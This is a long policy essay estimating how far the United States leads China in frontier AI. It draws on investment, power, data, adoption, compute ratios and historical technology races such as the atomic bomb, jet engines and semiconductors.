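The Chinese figure must also leave out much of what large companies themselves spend. According to Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, Alibaba alone plans to invest over $53 billion in three years, or nearly $18 billion a year. Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025, between four and five times Alibaba's planned annual average. The four largest American cloud companies together planned to spend $650 billion in 2026, so the American advantage is large on any of these measures.

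Private investment correctly indicated which country led, but it was much less useful for estimating the size of the lead. The United States had about 23 times China's recorded private investment, yet was only about five months ahead when Kimi K3 came out. Revenue may be a better guide to the next few years because companies can use it to pay for future models without relying on investors. 80,000 Hours reports that China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do.

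### Electricity and data

China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States and is adding capacity much faster. Since 2020 it has added nearly 2,000 gigawatts, compared with roughly 200 in the United States, according to Dan Wang's essay *America and China* in The Freedom Frequency. China also has 39 nuclear power plants under construction, while the United States has none.

Qian argues that this will not decide the frontier, for reasons including that China has less electricity per person and that industry uses almost two thirds of it. These objections are weak because a data centre needs spare power rather than a high national average, and China has plenty. The Next Web reports that China's reserve margin, the capacity beyond peak demand, has never fallen below 80%.

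Qian's stronger point is that electricity can't replace missing chips. All the world's AI data centres could draw about 30 gigawatts at the end of 2025, a tiny fraction of what China has added since 2020. Chinese developers already have enough power, so more of it won't help them much until they have more chips to run, though it does let them use less efficient ones. In the United States, an overstretched grid could slow data centre construction, which could still narrow the gap with China.

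American and Chinese laboratories first train their general models on largely the same, mostly Western, text from the internet. Only about 1.1% of web content is in Chinese, and much of what Chinese people write is in apps such as WeChat, whose text outside companies can't copy. This weakens the argument that China's large population and surveillance system give it an advantage in data.

The specialised training that follows a model's initial training has become more important. Qian cites estimates from the research firm SemiAnalysis that it took about 5% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined compute in early 2024 and would take 55% by late 2026. This training needs purpose-made exercises and expert answers, and China's industry for producing them is still young. Records from Chinese factories could be valuable for specialised industrial models, but they would have little effect on when a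 general model crosses a danger threshold.

### Which country uses AI more

Many observers accept that the United States has better models but argue that China is ahead in adoption, the everyday use of AI by firms, public bodies and households. The Stimson Center's *America is Running the Wrong AI Race* (2026) suggests that China may already be years ahead, using AI in factories, ports, power grids and hospitals. Kevin Rudd, a former Australian prime minister and a China specialist, said in October 2026 that China was many steps ahead.

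The figures behind such claims often measure something narrower than a lead in AI. The Cipher Brief's *America's AI Strategy Is Fighting the Last War*, an opinion article, cites more than 100 million daily users of ByteDance's chatbot Doubao and 700 million downloads of Alibaba's Qwen models. But ChatGPT has more than twice as many users in a week as Doubao has in a month, and the Qwen downloads come from all over the world. China also installed 295,000 industrial robots in the latest reporting period, against 34,200 in the United States. The gap reflects the size of Chinese manufacturing, and a robot that repeats one programmed movement needs no AI.

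Surveys of companies disagree about whether China leads in using AI. In July 2024 the software company SAS and Coleman Parkes Research found that 83% of Chinese organisations used generative AI, compared with 65% of American ones, but that a slightly larger share of American organisations had fully implemented it. McKinsey found in March 2025 that AI use was about equally widespread in North America and Greater China. CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race* concludes that it is unclear whether China has an advantage.

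Chinese government targets do not settle who leads either. The AI Plus plan of August 2025 calls for AI agents and smart devices to reach 70% penetration by 2027 and 90% by 2030. Minval's *Гонка ИИ выходит из-под контроля*, a Russian version of an article in Foreign Policy, notes that it is unclear what these percentages measure.

In November 2026, Foreign Affairs published the opposite argument, that the United States has the decisive advantage in adoption. According to the Russian version of the article in Minval, an Azerbaijani outlet, Chinese hospitals and local governments announced in early 2025 that they were using DeepSeek, but analysts found months later that the use was shallow. Many institutions had bought standalone machines and never connected the model to their other software. Small hospitals often lacked the information systems to supply the model with data, and many rural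 ones still kept patient records on paper. In the United States, 95% of doctors use electronic records.

According to the article, American companies use cloud computing more than twice as often as Chinese ones, and the American market for business software is about ten times as large. A company that already runs on such software can add AI with an update. The article also argues that American universities and companies work together more closely than Chinese ones do, and that central planning may direct Chinese officials towards vague priorities and protect products that would have failed under competition.

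This case is persuasive for offices and hospitals but weaker for factories. Much of its evidence concerns the conditions for adoption, and some of it is old: the figures on joint research by universities and companies cover 2015 to 2019, and an index of cloud services dates from 2022. Still, the case explains why the excitement over DeepSeek, and over the open-source agent OpenClaw in January 2026, led to less lasting use than the headlines suggested. A lead in adoption doesn't show who will build the next frontier model, except that paying customers help to fund it.

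### What forecasters expected between 2017 and 2021

Forecasters have used these indicators before, and some of their forecasts can now be checked. China's State Council published its AI development plan in 2017, and Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* identifies the plan as the source of American fears of losing an AI race. The plan stated aims rather than making a forecast. It called for China's AI industry to be competitive at a world-leading level by 2030 and set targets for the industry's output. China could meet that aim without ever having the best model. The deadline is more than three years away, and in late 2025 China's best model was about seven months behind the frontier.

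In 2018 Jeffrey Ding, then a researcher at Oxford, built an AI Potential Index from four groups of indicators covering hardware, data, research and the commercial AI sector. The United States scored 33 and China 17, with China ahead only in data. Ding used the result to question claims that China was about to overtake the United States, and so far he has been right about which country leads. The index could not show how many months ahead a two-to-one score put the United States. Start-up funding, one of its components, also shows how unstable such measures can be. In 2017 Chinese start-ups received 48% of the world's equity funding for AI start-ups and American ones 38%.

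Kai-Fu Lee, an investor who had run Google's business in China, came to a different conclusion in his book *AI Superpowers*, also from 2018. He expected China to match or overtake the United States because of its data, determined entrepreneurs, large supply of competent engineers and government support. He thought researchers had already made the great discovery, deep learning, so success would now depend on applying it. For AI in business, he expected the American advantage to shrink from 90–10 to 70–30 within five years.

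Five years later, in 2023, OpenAI released GPT-4, and no Chinese model matched it for 14 months. Discovery had not ended, and the new models depended on huge amounts of compute, which was not among the four factors that Lee stressed. His forecast for business also looks too favourable to China if the American market for business software is still ten times as large as China's. But Lee was right that China would be the main competitor.

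The US National Security Commission on AI, created by Congress and chaired by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, warned in 2021 that China could become the world's AI leader within a decade if current trends continued. It cited China's resources, talent and ambition. The trends did not continue, because the United States restricted chip exports from October 2022. The United States is still ahead more than halfway through that decade, but the forecast may have been right and the restrictions may have worked.

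Inferring results from resources has misled forecasters before. In 1957 the US Air Force wrongly estimated, from the capacity of Soviet factories, that the Soviet Union would have 500 intercontinental missiles by 1960. Among the AI forecasts, Ding's was the most accurate, and it was also the only one that considered chips separately. But one success is weak evidence for his choice of indicators, and all four documents were right to treat China as a serious competitor.

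### The case for the slower indicators

The indicators' failures so far have been in predicting the leader over a few years. They may be more informative over ten, because today's students and researchers will staff the laboratories of the 2030s. China's share of the most cited papers has nearly reached the American level. It trains many of the best researchers, and it can power far more data centres than it has chips to fill. Wang writes that he used to expect China to win in the long run for such reasons. If China could make enough advanced chips, or persuade the United States to sell them, it would have almost every other advantage.

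Another argument for China is the number of its AI companies. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts three American companies that compete for the frontier and dozens of Chinese ones that make competitive models. If one or two of these dozens fail, others can take their place. Unexpected competitors also appear. The phone maker Xiaomi released its first MiMo models in 2025, and within a year they handled nearly a fifth of the traffic on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models.

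More laboratories also mean more chances of a breakthrough. Suppose that each has a 5% chance of reaching the frontier in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one succeeds is 14% with three laboratories and 46% with 12. But 12 laboratories that have to share a limited supply of chips will each have worse odds than three that don't. Under American chip restrictions, dividing compute among so many companies may well hurt China's chances more than it helps them. Having many laboratories matters more for particular skills. ByteDance's Seedance is among the strongest video generators, and a specialised Chinese model could cross a danger threshold in one field while China trailed in general capability.

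Qian replies that talent, electricity and data will not change the frontier during any period when the United States might slow down. She argues that people who expect otherwise mistake ambitions for achievements, resources for usable capabilities and single examples for the whole industry. The evidence supports her view for the next few years. Researchers move slowly, and neither surplus power nor raw data makes up for a shortage of chips.

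Her argument depends on that shortage lasting, because China could put its spare electricity to use almost at once if chips became plentiful. Gul reports that the food-delivery company Meituan trained LongCat 2.0, released in June 2026, entirely on Chinese chips. By the end of that month it was among the three most popular models on the OpenRouter marketplace. This shows that a Chinese company can train a widely used model without Nvidia chips. It does not establish that Chinese chips can produce a frontier model, because popularity there reflects price as well as quality.

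## How long earlier technological leads lasted

Analysts can use earlier technological leads to judge the American lead in AI without relying on papers, patents or other present-day indicators. Forecasters call the frequency of an outcome among similar past cases its base rate. If five out of ten comparable leads ended within four years, an analyst would start with even odds that a new lead will last more than four years, then adjust for how it differs from the earlier ones.

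To build the base rate, the analyst chooses comparable cases and records how long each lead lasted, what ended or preserved it, and what people expected at the time. Comparing those expectations with what happened shows whether forecasters tend to err in one direction. The sample should also include leads that haven't ended, with their length so far treated as a minimum. Leaving them out would make leads look shorter than they are, because the longest ones are the least likely to have ended.

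A lead can also be measured in two ways. One is the gap between the leader and the follower, which in these cases is the time between their reaching a single achievement, such as a first bomb test. The other is how long the leader stays in front while the technology keeps improving. When Kimi K3 came out, the gap in AI was about five months, but American developers had been in front for more than three years.

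### The atomic bomb

The United States tested the first atomic bomb on 16 July 1945. The Soviet Union tested its own on 29 August 1949, four years and six weeks later. American guesses about how long the lead would last had varied widely. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who oversaw the bomb project's science for the government, thought in 1944 that another country could catch up in three or four years. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, thought the Soviet Union might need 20.

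Analysts at the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) then took up the question, and *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) traces their estimates. In October 1946 they expected a Soviet bomb between 1950 and 1953. In December 1947 they doubted that it would come before 1953. By July 1948 they gave mid-1950 as the earliest possible date and mid-1953 as the most probable, and they repeated this estimate five days before the Soviet test. In July 1948, then, they expected the American monopoly to last about five more years, but it ended 14 months later.

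The analysts relied on uranium because they thought they could measure it. The United States had nearly all the world's high-grade ore, which was at least 50% uranium, while Soviet ore often contained only 1–2%. The Americans and British brought foreign sources under their control, and from April 1946 Western governments restricted exports of equipment for processing uranium. The analysts assumed these restrictions were working.

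But by 1946 the Soviets were mining deposits in the Urals that the analysts had no direct evidence of. The analysts got indirect evidence in January 1947, when they learned that a chemical plant at Bitterfeld, in Soviet-occupied Germany, was shipping 30 tons of very pure calcium a month. The United States produced three to five tons a year. Making uranium metal was the only use for such pure calcium on that scale, and the shipments were enough to make up to 60 tons of uranium a month. The analysts calculated that known Soviet reserves could not support so large a programme, and they trusted the reserve figures over the evidence from the shipments.

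One of the analysts' calculations came close to the actual date. In June 1947 they assumed that the Soviet Union had just reached the point the United States had reached in December 1942, when its first reactor started up, and would continue at the American pace. This gave January 1950 as the earliest date for a bomb. The first Soviet reactor had actually started up in December 1946, and the bomb followed 32 months later, almost exactly as long as the Americans had taken. The Soviet Union was therefore four years behind at both the first reactor and the first bomb. In the terms used for AI, the backward-looking gap was a good guide to the forward-looking one. The analysts went wrong when they expected the Soviet Union, which had poor ore, to progress much more slowly than the United States had.

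Spies helped the Soviet Union keep that pace. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the American weapons laboratory, passed on detailed plans, and the Lyncean Group notes that the first Soviet bomb may have been very similar to the one dropped on Nagasaki. In August 1945, the United States also published an official account of its project that described the main ways of making the material for a bomb. German specialists also helped by producing uranium metal near Moscow. Steury adds that the Soviet Union had the advantage of knowing for certain, even without spies, that a bomb could work.

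The stolen plans could not replace mines and reactors. According to Weapons and Warfare, a military history blog, problems with the reactor that made plutonium delayed the first Soviet test by 18 months. In 1951 the Soviet Union tested a lighter and more powerful bomb of its own design, so the plans probably saved it no more than a couple of years. They may have saved much less, because the plutonium was not ready earlier.

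### Hydrogen bombs, satellites and missiles

The length of the American lead in hydrogen bombs depends on which weapons count as hydrogen bombs. In November 1952 the United States exploded a device the size of a small building, too large for any aircraft to carry. The Soviet Union tested a thermonuclear weapon nine months later, in August 1953. *The CIA and the Soviet Heavy Water Project*, published by the Wilson Center, reports that the timing shocked the Americans. But most of the Soviet weapon's energy came from fission, as in an ordinary atomic bomb, and its design could not be scaled up very far.

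In November 1955 the Soviet Union tested its first bomb that worked on the same principle as the American device, with a fission explosion compressing a separate store of fusion fuel. By that standard the gap was three years. But the Soviets dropped their bomb from an aircraft, which the United States did not do with a hydrogen bomb until six months later. The Americans were nine months ahead, three years ahead or half a year behind, depending on the definition. The same problem arises with AI if an analyst doesn't state a precise danger threshold before measuring the gap.

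The Soviet Union took the lead in space when it launched Sputnik, the first satellite, on 4 October 1957. The United States was able to launch Explorer 1 just four months later because the US Army already had a suitable rocket.

The Soviet Union made the first long-range flight of an intercontinental missile in August 1957, 15 months before an American Atlas missile flew its full range in November 1958. But the United States was first to put its missiles into service. The first Atlas missiles went on alert in October 1959, and the Soviet military formally accepted its missile in January 1960. By then American forecasters had begun to overestimate Soviet missile forces rather than underestimate them, as with the Air Force's estimate of 500 Soviet missiles.

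The philosopher Nick Bostrom collected such cases to judge how close a race to build highly capable AI might be. His table in *Superintelligence* (2014) lists when different countries obtained fission and fusion bombs, satellites, crewed spaceflight, intercontinental missiles and missiles with several warheads. In most of these races, the second superpower followed the first within a few years. But Bostrom chose technologies that both superpowers badly wanted, and each spent whatever it took to match the other. The table is therefore a reasonable guide to all-out races between states, but not to technological leads in general.

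### Jet engines, lithography and Soviet computers

Some leads have lasted much longer. *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (Gilli and Gilli, 2019) argues that military technology has become so complex that imitation no longer saves much time or money. International relations scholars often assume the opposite, that a follower can catch up quickly by using the leader's research for free. Gilli and Gilli compare a battleship with a fighter jet. Britain completed HMS Dreadnought, which made earlier battleships obsolete, in December 1906, and Germany had its own version in service less than three years later. China's J-20 stealth fighter entered service in 2017, about 12 years after the American F-22, and at first it flew with Russian engines.

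Fighter engines show why military technology has become hard to copy. In The Diplomat's *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019), the same two scholars point out that even a 0.1% chance of engine failure is unacceptable in a single-engine fighter. To make an engine more reliable than that, a manufacturer has to control materials, temperatures and tiny tolerances in thousands of parts. Much of the skill is tacit, meaning that people learn it by practice and can't fully write it down. War on the Rocks quotes former US defence secretary Ashton Carter and his co-authors as saying that such knowledge "can hardly be stolen."

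A critic in The Diplomat (2019) argues that Gilli and Gilli give too little weight to law and trade. Export controls and patents stop companies from selling what a follower needs, and treaties against the spread of weapons exist because technical barriers alone are not enough. The arms trade, on the other hand, helps followers, because they can buy what they cannot make. This matters for AI because a lead that rests on export controls, unlike one that rests on the technology's complexity, may not survive a change of government.

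Even a lead this long was shorter than officials expected. In 2009 the US defence secretary, Robert Gates, said that China would have no fighters of the F-22's generation by 2020, but by then it had dozens. In December 2024 China flew two new tailless designs in public view, so the American lead in stealth may well be shrinking.

Lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon with light, are the clearest case of a lead that still holds. The most advanced ones use extreme ultraviolet light, and only the Dutch company ASML sells them. Chipmakers have used them in mass production since about 2019. ASML depends on specialised suppliers for the mirrors and lasers, so a rival would have to match a whole network of companies. Export controls did not create this lead. The Japanese companies Nikon and Canon, which once led the industry, failed to produce a competing machine, although American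 officials had kept Japanese companies out of an important research partnership in the 1990s.

The Soviet Union tried to shorten its lag in computing by copying. In the late 1960s its planners chose to build machines compatible with IBM's System/360, an American computer family first delivered in 1965, hoping to use the large stock of software already written for it. The first Soviet copies went into production around 1972, about seven years after the originals, and IBM had by then announced the next generation.

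Knowing how the American computers worked didn't enable Soviet factories to make reliable chips and disk drives in large numbers. Copying American computers also drew engineers away from Soviet designs, some of which had been good. A country that copies finished products can stay just as far behind for as long as the leader keeps improving its own.

### Memory chips, leading-edge chips, batteries and solar panels

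American companies lost the memory chip market even though making the chips takes a great deal of tacit skill. Intel brought out the first successful modern memory chip in 1970. In 1980 Hewlett-Packard, a large buyer, reported that Japanese memory chips failed much less often than American ones. By the early 1980s Japanese companies were selling most of the latest generation, and in 1985 Intel left the business. Japanese manufacturers could license American patents, buy American equipment and sell to American customers. They also kept investing heavily when demand fell.

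Intel's lead in manufacturing the most advanced processors disappeared faster. In 2012 Intel was selling chips with a new three-dimensional transistor, about three years before the Taiwanese company TSMC could make anything similar. Intel planned to introduce its later 10-nanometre process around 2016 but could not produce chips with it in volume until 2019. TSMC had started volume production with a comparable process in 2018. Intel lost its three-year lead in about six years, partly because it made a mistake and partly because orders for phone chips gave TSMC the money and practice to improve. Taiwan now makes 90% of the world's advanced chips, according to *ASPI’s two-decade Critical Technology Tracker* (Wong Leung, Robin and Cave, 2024).

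The Chinese government set out to take the lead in batteries and succeeded. Researchers in Japan and the United States developed the lithium-ion battery, and Sony first sold it in 1991. More than 20 years ago, the Chinese government decided to make the country a world leader in electric vehicles. Wong Leung and colleagues report that it appointed a former Audi engineer as science minister in 2007 and spent about $29 billion on subsidies and tax breaks between 2009 and 2022. China made 77% of the world's electric batteries in 2022, and two Chinese companies made half of the world's electric vehicle batteries.

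Solar panels followed a similar course. American researchers built the first practical silicon cell in 1954, and Japan became the largest producer around 1999. China overtook Japan within about ten years and now makes more than four fifths of the world's panels. German subsidies for installing panels helped create the demand that Chinese factories met. In both industries, Chinese manufacturers could buy foreign machinery and sell abroad, so their products became cheaper and better as they produced more.

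### The leads side by side

The table shows how long a follower took to match a single achievement or, where leadership of a whole industry changed hands, how long the previous leader had been ahead.

| Technology | Leader, then follower | Length of lead | Expectation at the time | What ended or preserved it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modern battleship, 1906 | Britain, Germany | Gap of 34 months | No clear forecast | Germany had similar shipyards |
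| Atomic bomb, 1945 | United States, Soviet Union | Gap of 49 months | 3 to 20 years | A huge state effort, helped by spies |
| Hydrogen bomb, 1952 | United States, Soviet Union | Gap of 9 or 37 months | Longer than 9 months | Soviet research already under way |
| Satellite, 1957 | Soviet Union, United States | Gap of 4 months | Surprise at the Soviet lead | An American rocket already existed |
| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | Soviet Union, United States | Gap of 15 months | Exaggerated fears of a Soviet lead | A parallel American programme |
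| Compatible computers, 1965 | United States, Soviet Union | Gap of about 7 years | Copying would save time | Poor Soviet components |
| F-22-class stealth fighter, 2005 | United States, China | Gap of about 12 years | No Chinese equivalent by 2020 | Engines, software and restricted trade |
| Extreme ultraviolet lithography, 2019 | Netherlands, nobody yet | At least 7 years | Many engineers doubted it would work | A network of specialised suppliers |
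| Memory chips, 1970 | United States, Japan | About 12 years in front | Fear of Japan came late | Better quality and steady investment |
| Leading-edge processors | United States, Taiwan | Decades in front, until about 2018 | Intel planned its next process for 2016 | Intel's delay and TSMC's volume |
| Lithium-ion batteries, 1991 | Japan, China | About 20 years in front | China planned to lead | Subsidies and a large home market |
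| Solar panels, 1999 | Japan, China | Under 10 years in front | Germany hoped to build its own industry | Cheap mass production |

The median gap in the first five rows is 15 months if the Soviet device of 1953 counts as a hydrogen bomb and 34 months if it does not. The definition matters this much because there are so few cases. Both medians are longer than the present gap in AI, which is roughly five to eight months. An AI lead of one to two years, which Anthropic thinks possible by 2028, would not be unusual compared with the leads in these races.

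People in the leading country have often overestimated their lead. The CIA did so with the atomic bomb, Gates with the stealth fighter, and Intel with its next manufacturing process. The main exception is the missile estimates of 1957, made when the United States believed it was behind. Analysts therefore have some reason to discount forecasts from inside the leading country.

### What a count of research papers can show

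The Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a think tank, tracks many more technologies. Its tracker covered 64 in 2024, from radar to vaccines. The United States led in 60 between 2003 and 2007, and in seven between 2019 and 2023. The number China led in rose from three to 57. The Strategist's *ASPI's Critical Technology Tracker*, which reports the tracker's 2026 update, gives China the lead in 69 of 74 technologies.

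The tracker measures research papers rather than products. According to ASPI's *Methodology* (2024), the institute searches a large database for papers on each technology and keeps the most cited 10% from each year. It divides the credit for each paper equally among its authors. If a paper has five authors, each receives 20%, and an author who works at two institutions passes 10% to each. The country with the most credit over five years leads.

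For each technology, ASPI also rates the risk that one country will gain a monopoly. It rates the risk as high if the leading country has at least three times as much highly cited research as the next one and at least eight of the ten best institutions. In 2026 ASPI rated the risk as high for 41 of the 74 technologies, and China led in all 41.

A country's share of research can be a misleading measure of its technological lead. China produced more than 70% of the highly cited research on advanced aircraft engines in 2023, and all ten of the top institutions were Chinese. Yet Wong Leung and colleagues write that the United States still has the more advanced industry, and that China publishes so much partly because it is trying to catch up. Taiwan, by contrast, ranks only seventh in recent research on advanced chips, although its factories make nearly all of them. It ranked second between 2008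 and 2010, which suggests that strong research may precede strong manufacturing by about ten years.

The count also misses secret work. Wong Leung and colleagues suggest that American research on some military technologies became classified earlier than research elsewhere, so a fall in published papers may not mean that less research is being done. The result also depends on which technologies are counted. Wang Yanbo, a science-policy researcher at the University of Hong Kong, notes in e-mc2.gr's *China leads research in 90% of crucial technologies* that China is more likely to lead in new fields, where it has concentrated its efforts, than in established ones such as semiconductors. ASPI also has its own interests. The Australian government paid for part of the 2024 update, and ASPI uses the results to argue for more research spending.

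The Strategist's *ASPI's Critical Technology Tracker* (2025) gives China such a large lead in research on generative AI, the kind that produces text and images, that ASPI rates the risk of a Chinese monopoly as high. Yet American companies built the best models from 2020 to 2024, the years the figures cover. Like other counts of papers, the tracker doesn't reliably show which country has the most advanced technology.

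It is more useful as a record of how long research leads last. By 2013–2017, ten years after the first period, China had overtaken the United States in 28 of the 64 technologies, and by 2019–2023 it had done so in most of the rest. The growth of Chinese science explains most of the 64 cases, so they are not independent. Still, they make it hard to believe that an American advantage in research will last for decades just because it has already lasted that long.

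### Ding's case for spreading over inventing

Ding, the political scientist who expects AI to spread slowly through armies, doubts that being first matters much for national power. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he argues against what he calls the leading-sector theory. In this widely held theory, according to a review published by the International Monetary Fund (IMF, 2024), the advantage in past industrial revolutions went to the country that dominated the newest industries. Ding believes it went to the country that spread a general-purpose technology most widely. A general-purpose technology, such as electricity, has uses in almost every part of the economy.

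He builds the argument on three industrial revolutions:

- **Britain** did well in the first because it had many mechanics and engineers who could put machinery to work across the economy.
- **The United States** overtook Britain in the second by spreading machine tools and interchangeable parts, while Germany made many of the great discoveries in chemistry.
- **Japan** led in consumer electronics and memory chips in the 1980s, but computers spread further through the American economy, and productivity there rose in the 1990s.

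He thinks training made the difference, because a country needs many ordinary engineers more than it needs a few brilliant inventors. He concludes that the United States is better placed than China to spread AI.

*Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025) collects reviews by scholars who accept much of this but raise serious objections. Daniel Drezner, a political scientist at Tufts University, says the theory explains the past better than it predicts the future, because nobody can be sure in advance which technologies will be general-purpose. David Kang of the University of Southern California gives a simpler reason for Japan's failure to overtake the United States: Japan had far fewer people. China has four times the American population, so it could match the American economy with a quarter of the output per person.

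Ding replies that power depends on efficiency as well as size. In the early 1990s, Japan's economy reached 71% of the size of America's, with output per person at about 85% of the American level, so Japan was a real challenger. China's economy is now around 65% of the size of America's, with much lower output per person. This is a fair answer about Japan in the 1990s, but it doesn't refute Kang's point that China has more room to grow than Japan ever had.

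Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen of the University of California, Irvine, ask whether AI might differ from earlier technologies because it replaces workers quickly and could drive its own spread. If so, the decades that electricity took to spread would be a poor guide to how long AI will take. Slow spread through the economy, like slow spread through armies, does little to delay misuse. But under Ding's theory, the United States could lose a lead of several months in frontier models without losing its economic position.

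### Features that AI models and AI chips share with these cases

Making jet engines and lithography machines depends more on tacit manufacturing skill than making atomic bombs does. The first Soviet bomb had to work once, but an engine has to work for thousands of hours and a chip factory has to repeat the same result millions of times. Making AI chips clearly depends on this kind of skill too. Training a frontier model also takes practical skill, such as keeping thousands of chips working together for months, but the finished model is a file, and someone who obtains it doesn't need that skill to use it.

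Seeing the leader's result also helps a follower when the main uncertainty is whether something can be done at all. The 1945 atomic explosions settled that question for Soviet physicists. AI developers reveal the same information whenever they release a model. DeepSeek-R1, for example, followed OpenAI's first reasoning model by only four months. Seeing a working chip or engine is less useful, because everyone already knows it is possible and the hard part is making it.

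Models cost far less to copy than anything else in the table. Copying a file costs almost nothing, and a follower without the file can use distillation. To copy an AI chip, a rival needs a factory that costs tens of billions of dollars, and export controls may prevent it from buying the most advanced lithography machines.

A large enough effort can overcome high costs. The Soviet Union gave its bomb project priority over almost everything else while much of the country was still in ruins, and China supported electric vehicles for more than ten years. China also treats both AI models and chips as national priorities, so a lead in either doesn't look safe in this respect, although spending has so far produced faster progress in batteries than in jet engines.

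On three of these four features, AI models resemble the technologies that followers matched quickly, and AI chips resemble those that took followers longer to match. Because training large models requires chips, a lead in models may last longer than the models' features alone suggest.

Tacit skill alone has not preserved a technological lead. Memory chips and advanced processors required as much tacit skill as almost any product, yet American companies lost their lead in both to companies in friendly countries that could buy the same equipment and sell to the same customers. Restrictions alone, such as the uranium controls of 1946, have not been enough either. The leads over the Soviet Union in computing and over China in jet engines involved both difficult manufacturing and limits on trade. AI chips today also involve both, but two or three cases are too few to show that the combination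 will keep working.

### How the choice of cases affects the answer

The cases in the table are not a random sample. People write about dramatic races, and the hydrogen bomb is more memorable than the hundreds of industrial processes that a second country adopted with little notice. Historians also know how each case ended before they choose it. Someone could pick solar panels and satellites to show that leads are fragile, or jet engines to show that they last.

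The start date can change the result as much as the choice of case. China's gap is 34 years rather than 12 if measured from 1983, when the first American stealth aircraft entered service. Four of the 12 rows cover the same two rivals in the same 13 years, so they are better evidence about the Cold War than about technology in general.

A country can lose its lead without knowing it if its rival works in secret. According to the National Security Archive, an American network for detecting nuclear tests was not operating routinely until the spring of 1949, a few months before the Soviet test. If the Soviet reactor had worked on time, the American monopoly might have ended well before the US government knew. The American lead in AI could also end unnoticed if a Chinese laboratory kept its best model for internal use.

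The longest leads are often ones that nobody tried hard to end. The United States landed people on the Moon in 1969, and no other country has done so. The Soviet Union gave up its programme in the 1970s, and for decades no other government thought a Moon landing worth the cost. Such cases deserve little weight in judging how long a lead in AI will last, because China's companies and government are trying hard to catch up.

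## How chips and copying widen or narrow the gap

Chinese laboratories have roughly a sixteenth of the compute available to the leading American ones, which should leave them further behind than they are. An analyst can estimate how much of their progress comes from following the leader by comparing the gap expected from that shortage with the actual gap.

### The gap that compute alone should produce

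Effective compute is compute multiplied by the efficiency gained from better methods and data. Suppose that the leader's effective compute grows by a factor g every year, and that the follower uses equally good methods but has only 1/r as much compute. The follower is as capable today as the leader was T years ago if the leader's effective compute has grown r-fold since then, so g^T = r. Taking logarithms gives

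gap in years = log(compute ratio) / log(yearly growth of effective compute)

With a ratio of 16, the gap is about 21 months at fivefold annual growth and about 12 months at 15-fold growth. Effective compute grows 15-fold in a year if companies install enough new chips to multiply their compute by five and better methods triple what each chip achieves. The higher rate suits the formula better because a follower that waits a year gains a year of better methods as well as new chips.

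Because the gap depends on the logarithm of the ratio, even large changes in the ratio change the gap only a little. At 15-fold growth, doubling the ratio adds three months to the gap, whether the ratio rises from 5 to 10 or from 25 to 50.

The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American innovation policy think tank, estimates the gap from compute at about 13 months. According to ChinaTalk, IFP started from the 16-fold ratio and applied the past relationship between compute and capability. In the formula, a 13-month gap implies that effective compute grows about 13-fold a year. IFP then estimated that distillation recovers half of this lead, or 6.5 months, drawing on DeepSeek's experiments in training smaller models on R1's outputs. 80,000 Hours compares this to giving Chinese companies four times as many chips, which is consistent with the formula because, at 13-fold annual growth, a fourfold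 increase in compute closes 6.5 months of the gap.

The formula works only if the ratio stays about the same for as long as the gap lasts and both sides divide their chips in similar ways between training, experiments and serving customers. A company that puts most of its chips into one model can get that model closer to the frontier than the formula predicts.

### Why counts of compute range from five to fifty

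Other estimates put the American advantage well below or well above a factor of 16. According to the online journal Just Security, the Federal Reserve found in October 2025 that the United States controlled about 74% of the world's high-end AI compute and China 14%, a ratio of 5.3. The United States makes about 50 times as much AI computing power as China, according to 80,000 Hours.

| What the ratio compares | Ratio | Gap in months at 5-fold growth | Gap in months at 13-fold growth |
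|---|---|---|---|
| High-end AI compute of each country, 2025 | 5.3 | 12 | 8 |
| Compute available to leading laboratories | 16 | 21 | 13 |
| Nvidia's output against Huawei's, 2026 | 26 | 24 | 15 |
| AI compute that each country makes | 50 | 29 | 18 |

The production figures are high because they leave out the American chips that Chinese companies buy, smuggle or rent. 80,000 Hours expects American chips to supply about two thirds of Chinese AI compute by the end of 2027. Suppose China makes one unit of compute and the United States makes 50. If Chinese chips are a third of what Chinese companies use, those companies have three units, two of them American. That leaves 48 units for everyone else, 16 times as many. The calculation is rough because it mixes yearly production with installed chips, but it shows that ratios of 50 and 16 can both be right.

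The Federal Reserve's lower ratio covers whole countries, including many chips that never train a frontier model. It is also older, and a ratio of five becomes ten in a year if the American stock of chips triples while China's grows by half. The ratio between individual laboratories can be much larger than the national one. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai (also known as Zhipu AI) combined.

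A ratio for laboratories is better here, because laboratories build the models whose dates matter, but the choice of ratio strongly affects the conclusion. With a ratio of 5.3 and 13-fold annual growth, compute alone would put China eight months behind. That is close to the observed gap, leaving almost no difference for copying to account for.

### Where Chinese laboratories get their chips

80,000 Hours notes that the American and Dutch governments have kept the most advanced lithography machines from China since 2019. Since December 2024, American export controls have also covered the fast memory that AI chips need. Without that memory, a chip is idle much of the time because data reaches it too slowly.

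Memory is now the main limit on Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, against 5.9 million for Nvidia. Half of Huawei's chips will use a slower kind of memory. Another 430,000 will use foreign memory that the company stockpiled or smuggled earlier, and only about 240,000 will use fast memory made in China.

Huawei's chips are also weaker. Its best model does about half as much arithmetic per second as Nvidia's H100, which went on sale in 2022. Measured in H100 equivalents, Huawei's output for 2026 comes to 880,000 chips and Nvidia's to 23 million, so Huawei makes less than 4% as much compute, or 6% at the top of Epoch AI's margin of error. Huawei partly compensates by connecting hundreds of chips into one system, compared with Nvidia's 72, but Huawei's software uses each chip less efficiently.

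Chinese companies therefore still want American chips, and some of the trade is legal. In January 2026 the United States approved sales of the H200, one of Nvidia's top chips, but Beijing told its AI companies to hold off on buying it to protect Chinese chipmakers. According to 80,000 Hours, Chinese companies then bought more than a million Nvidia graphics cards, which are normally used by gamers and designers and fall just below the export limits.

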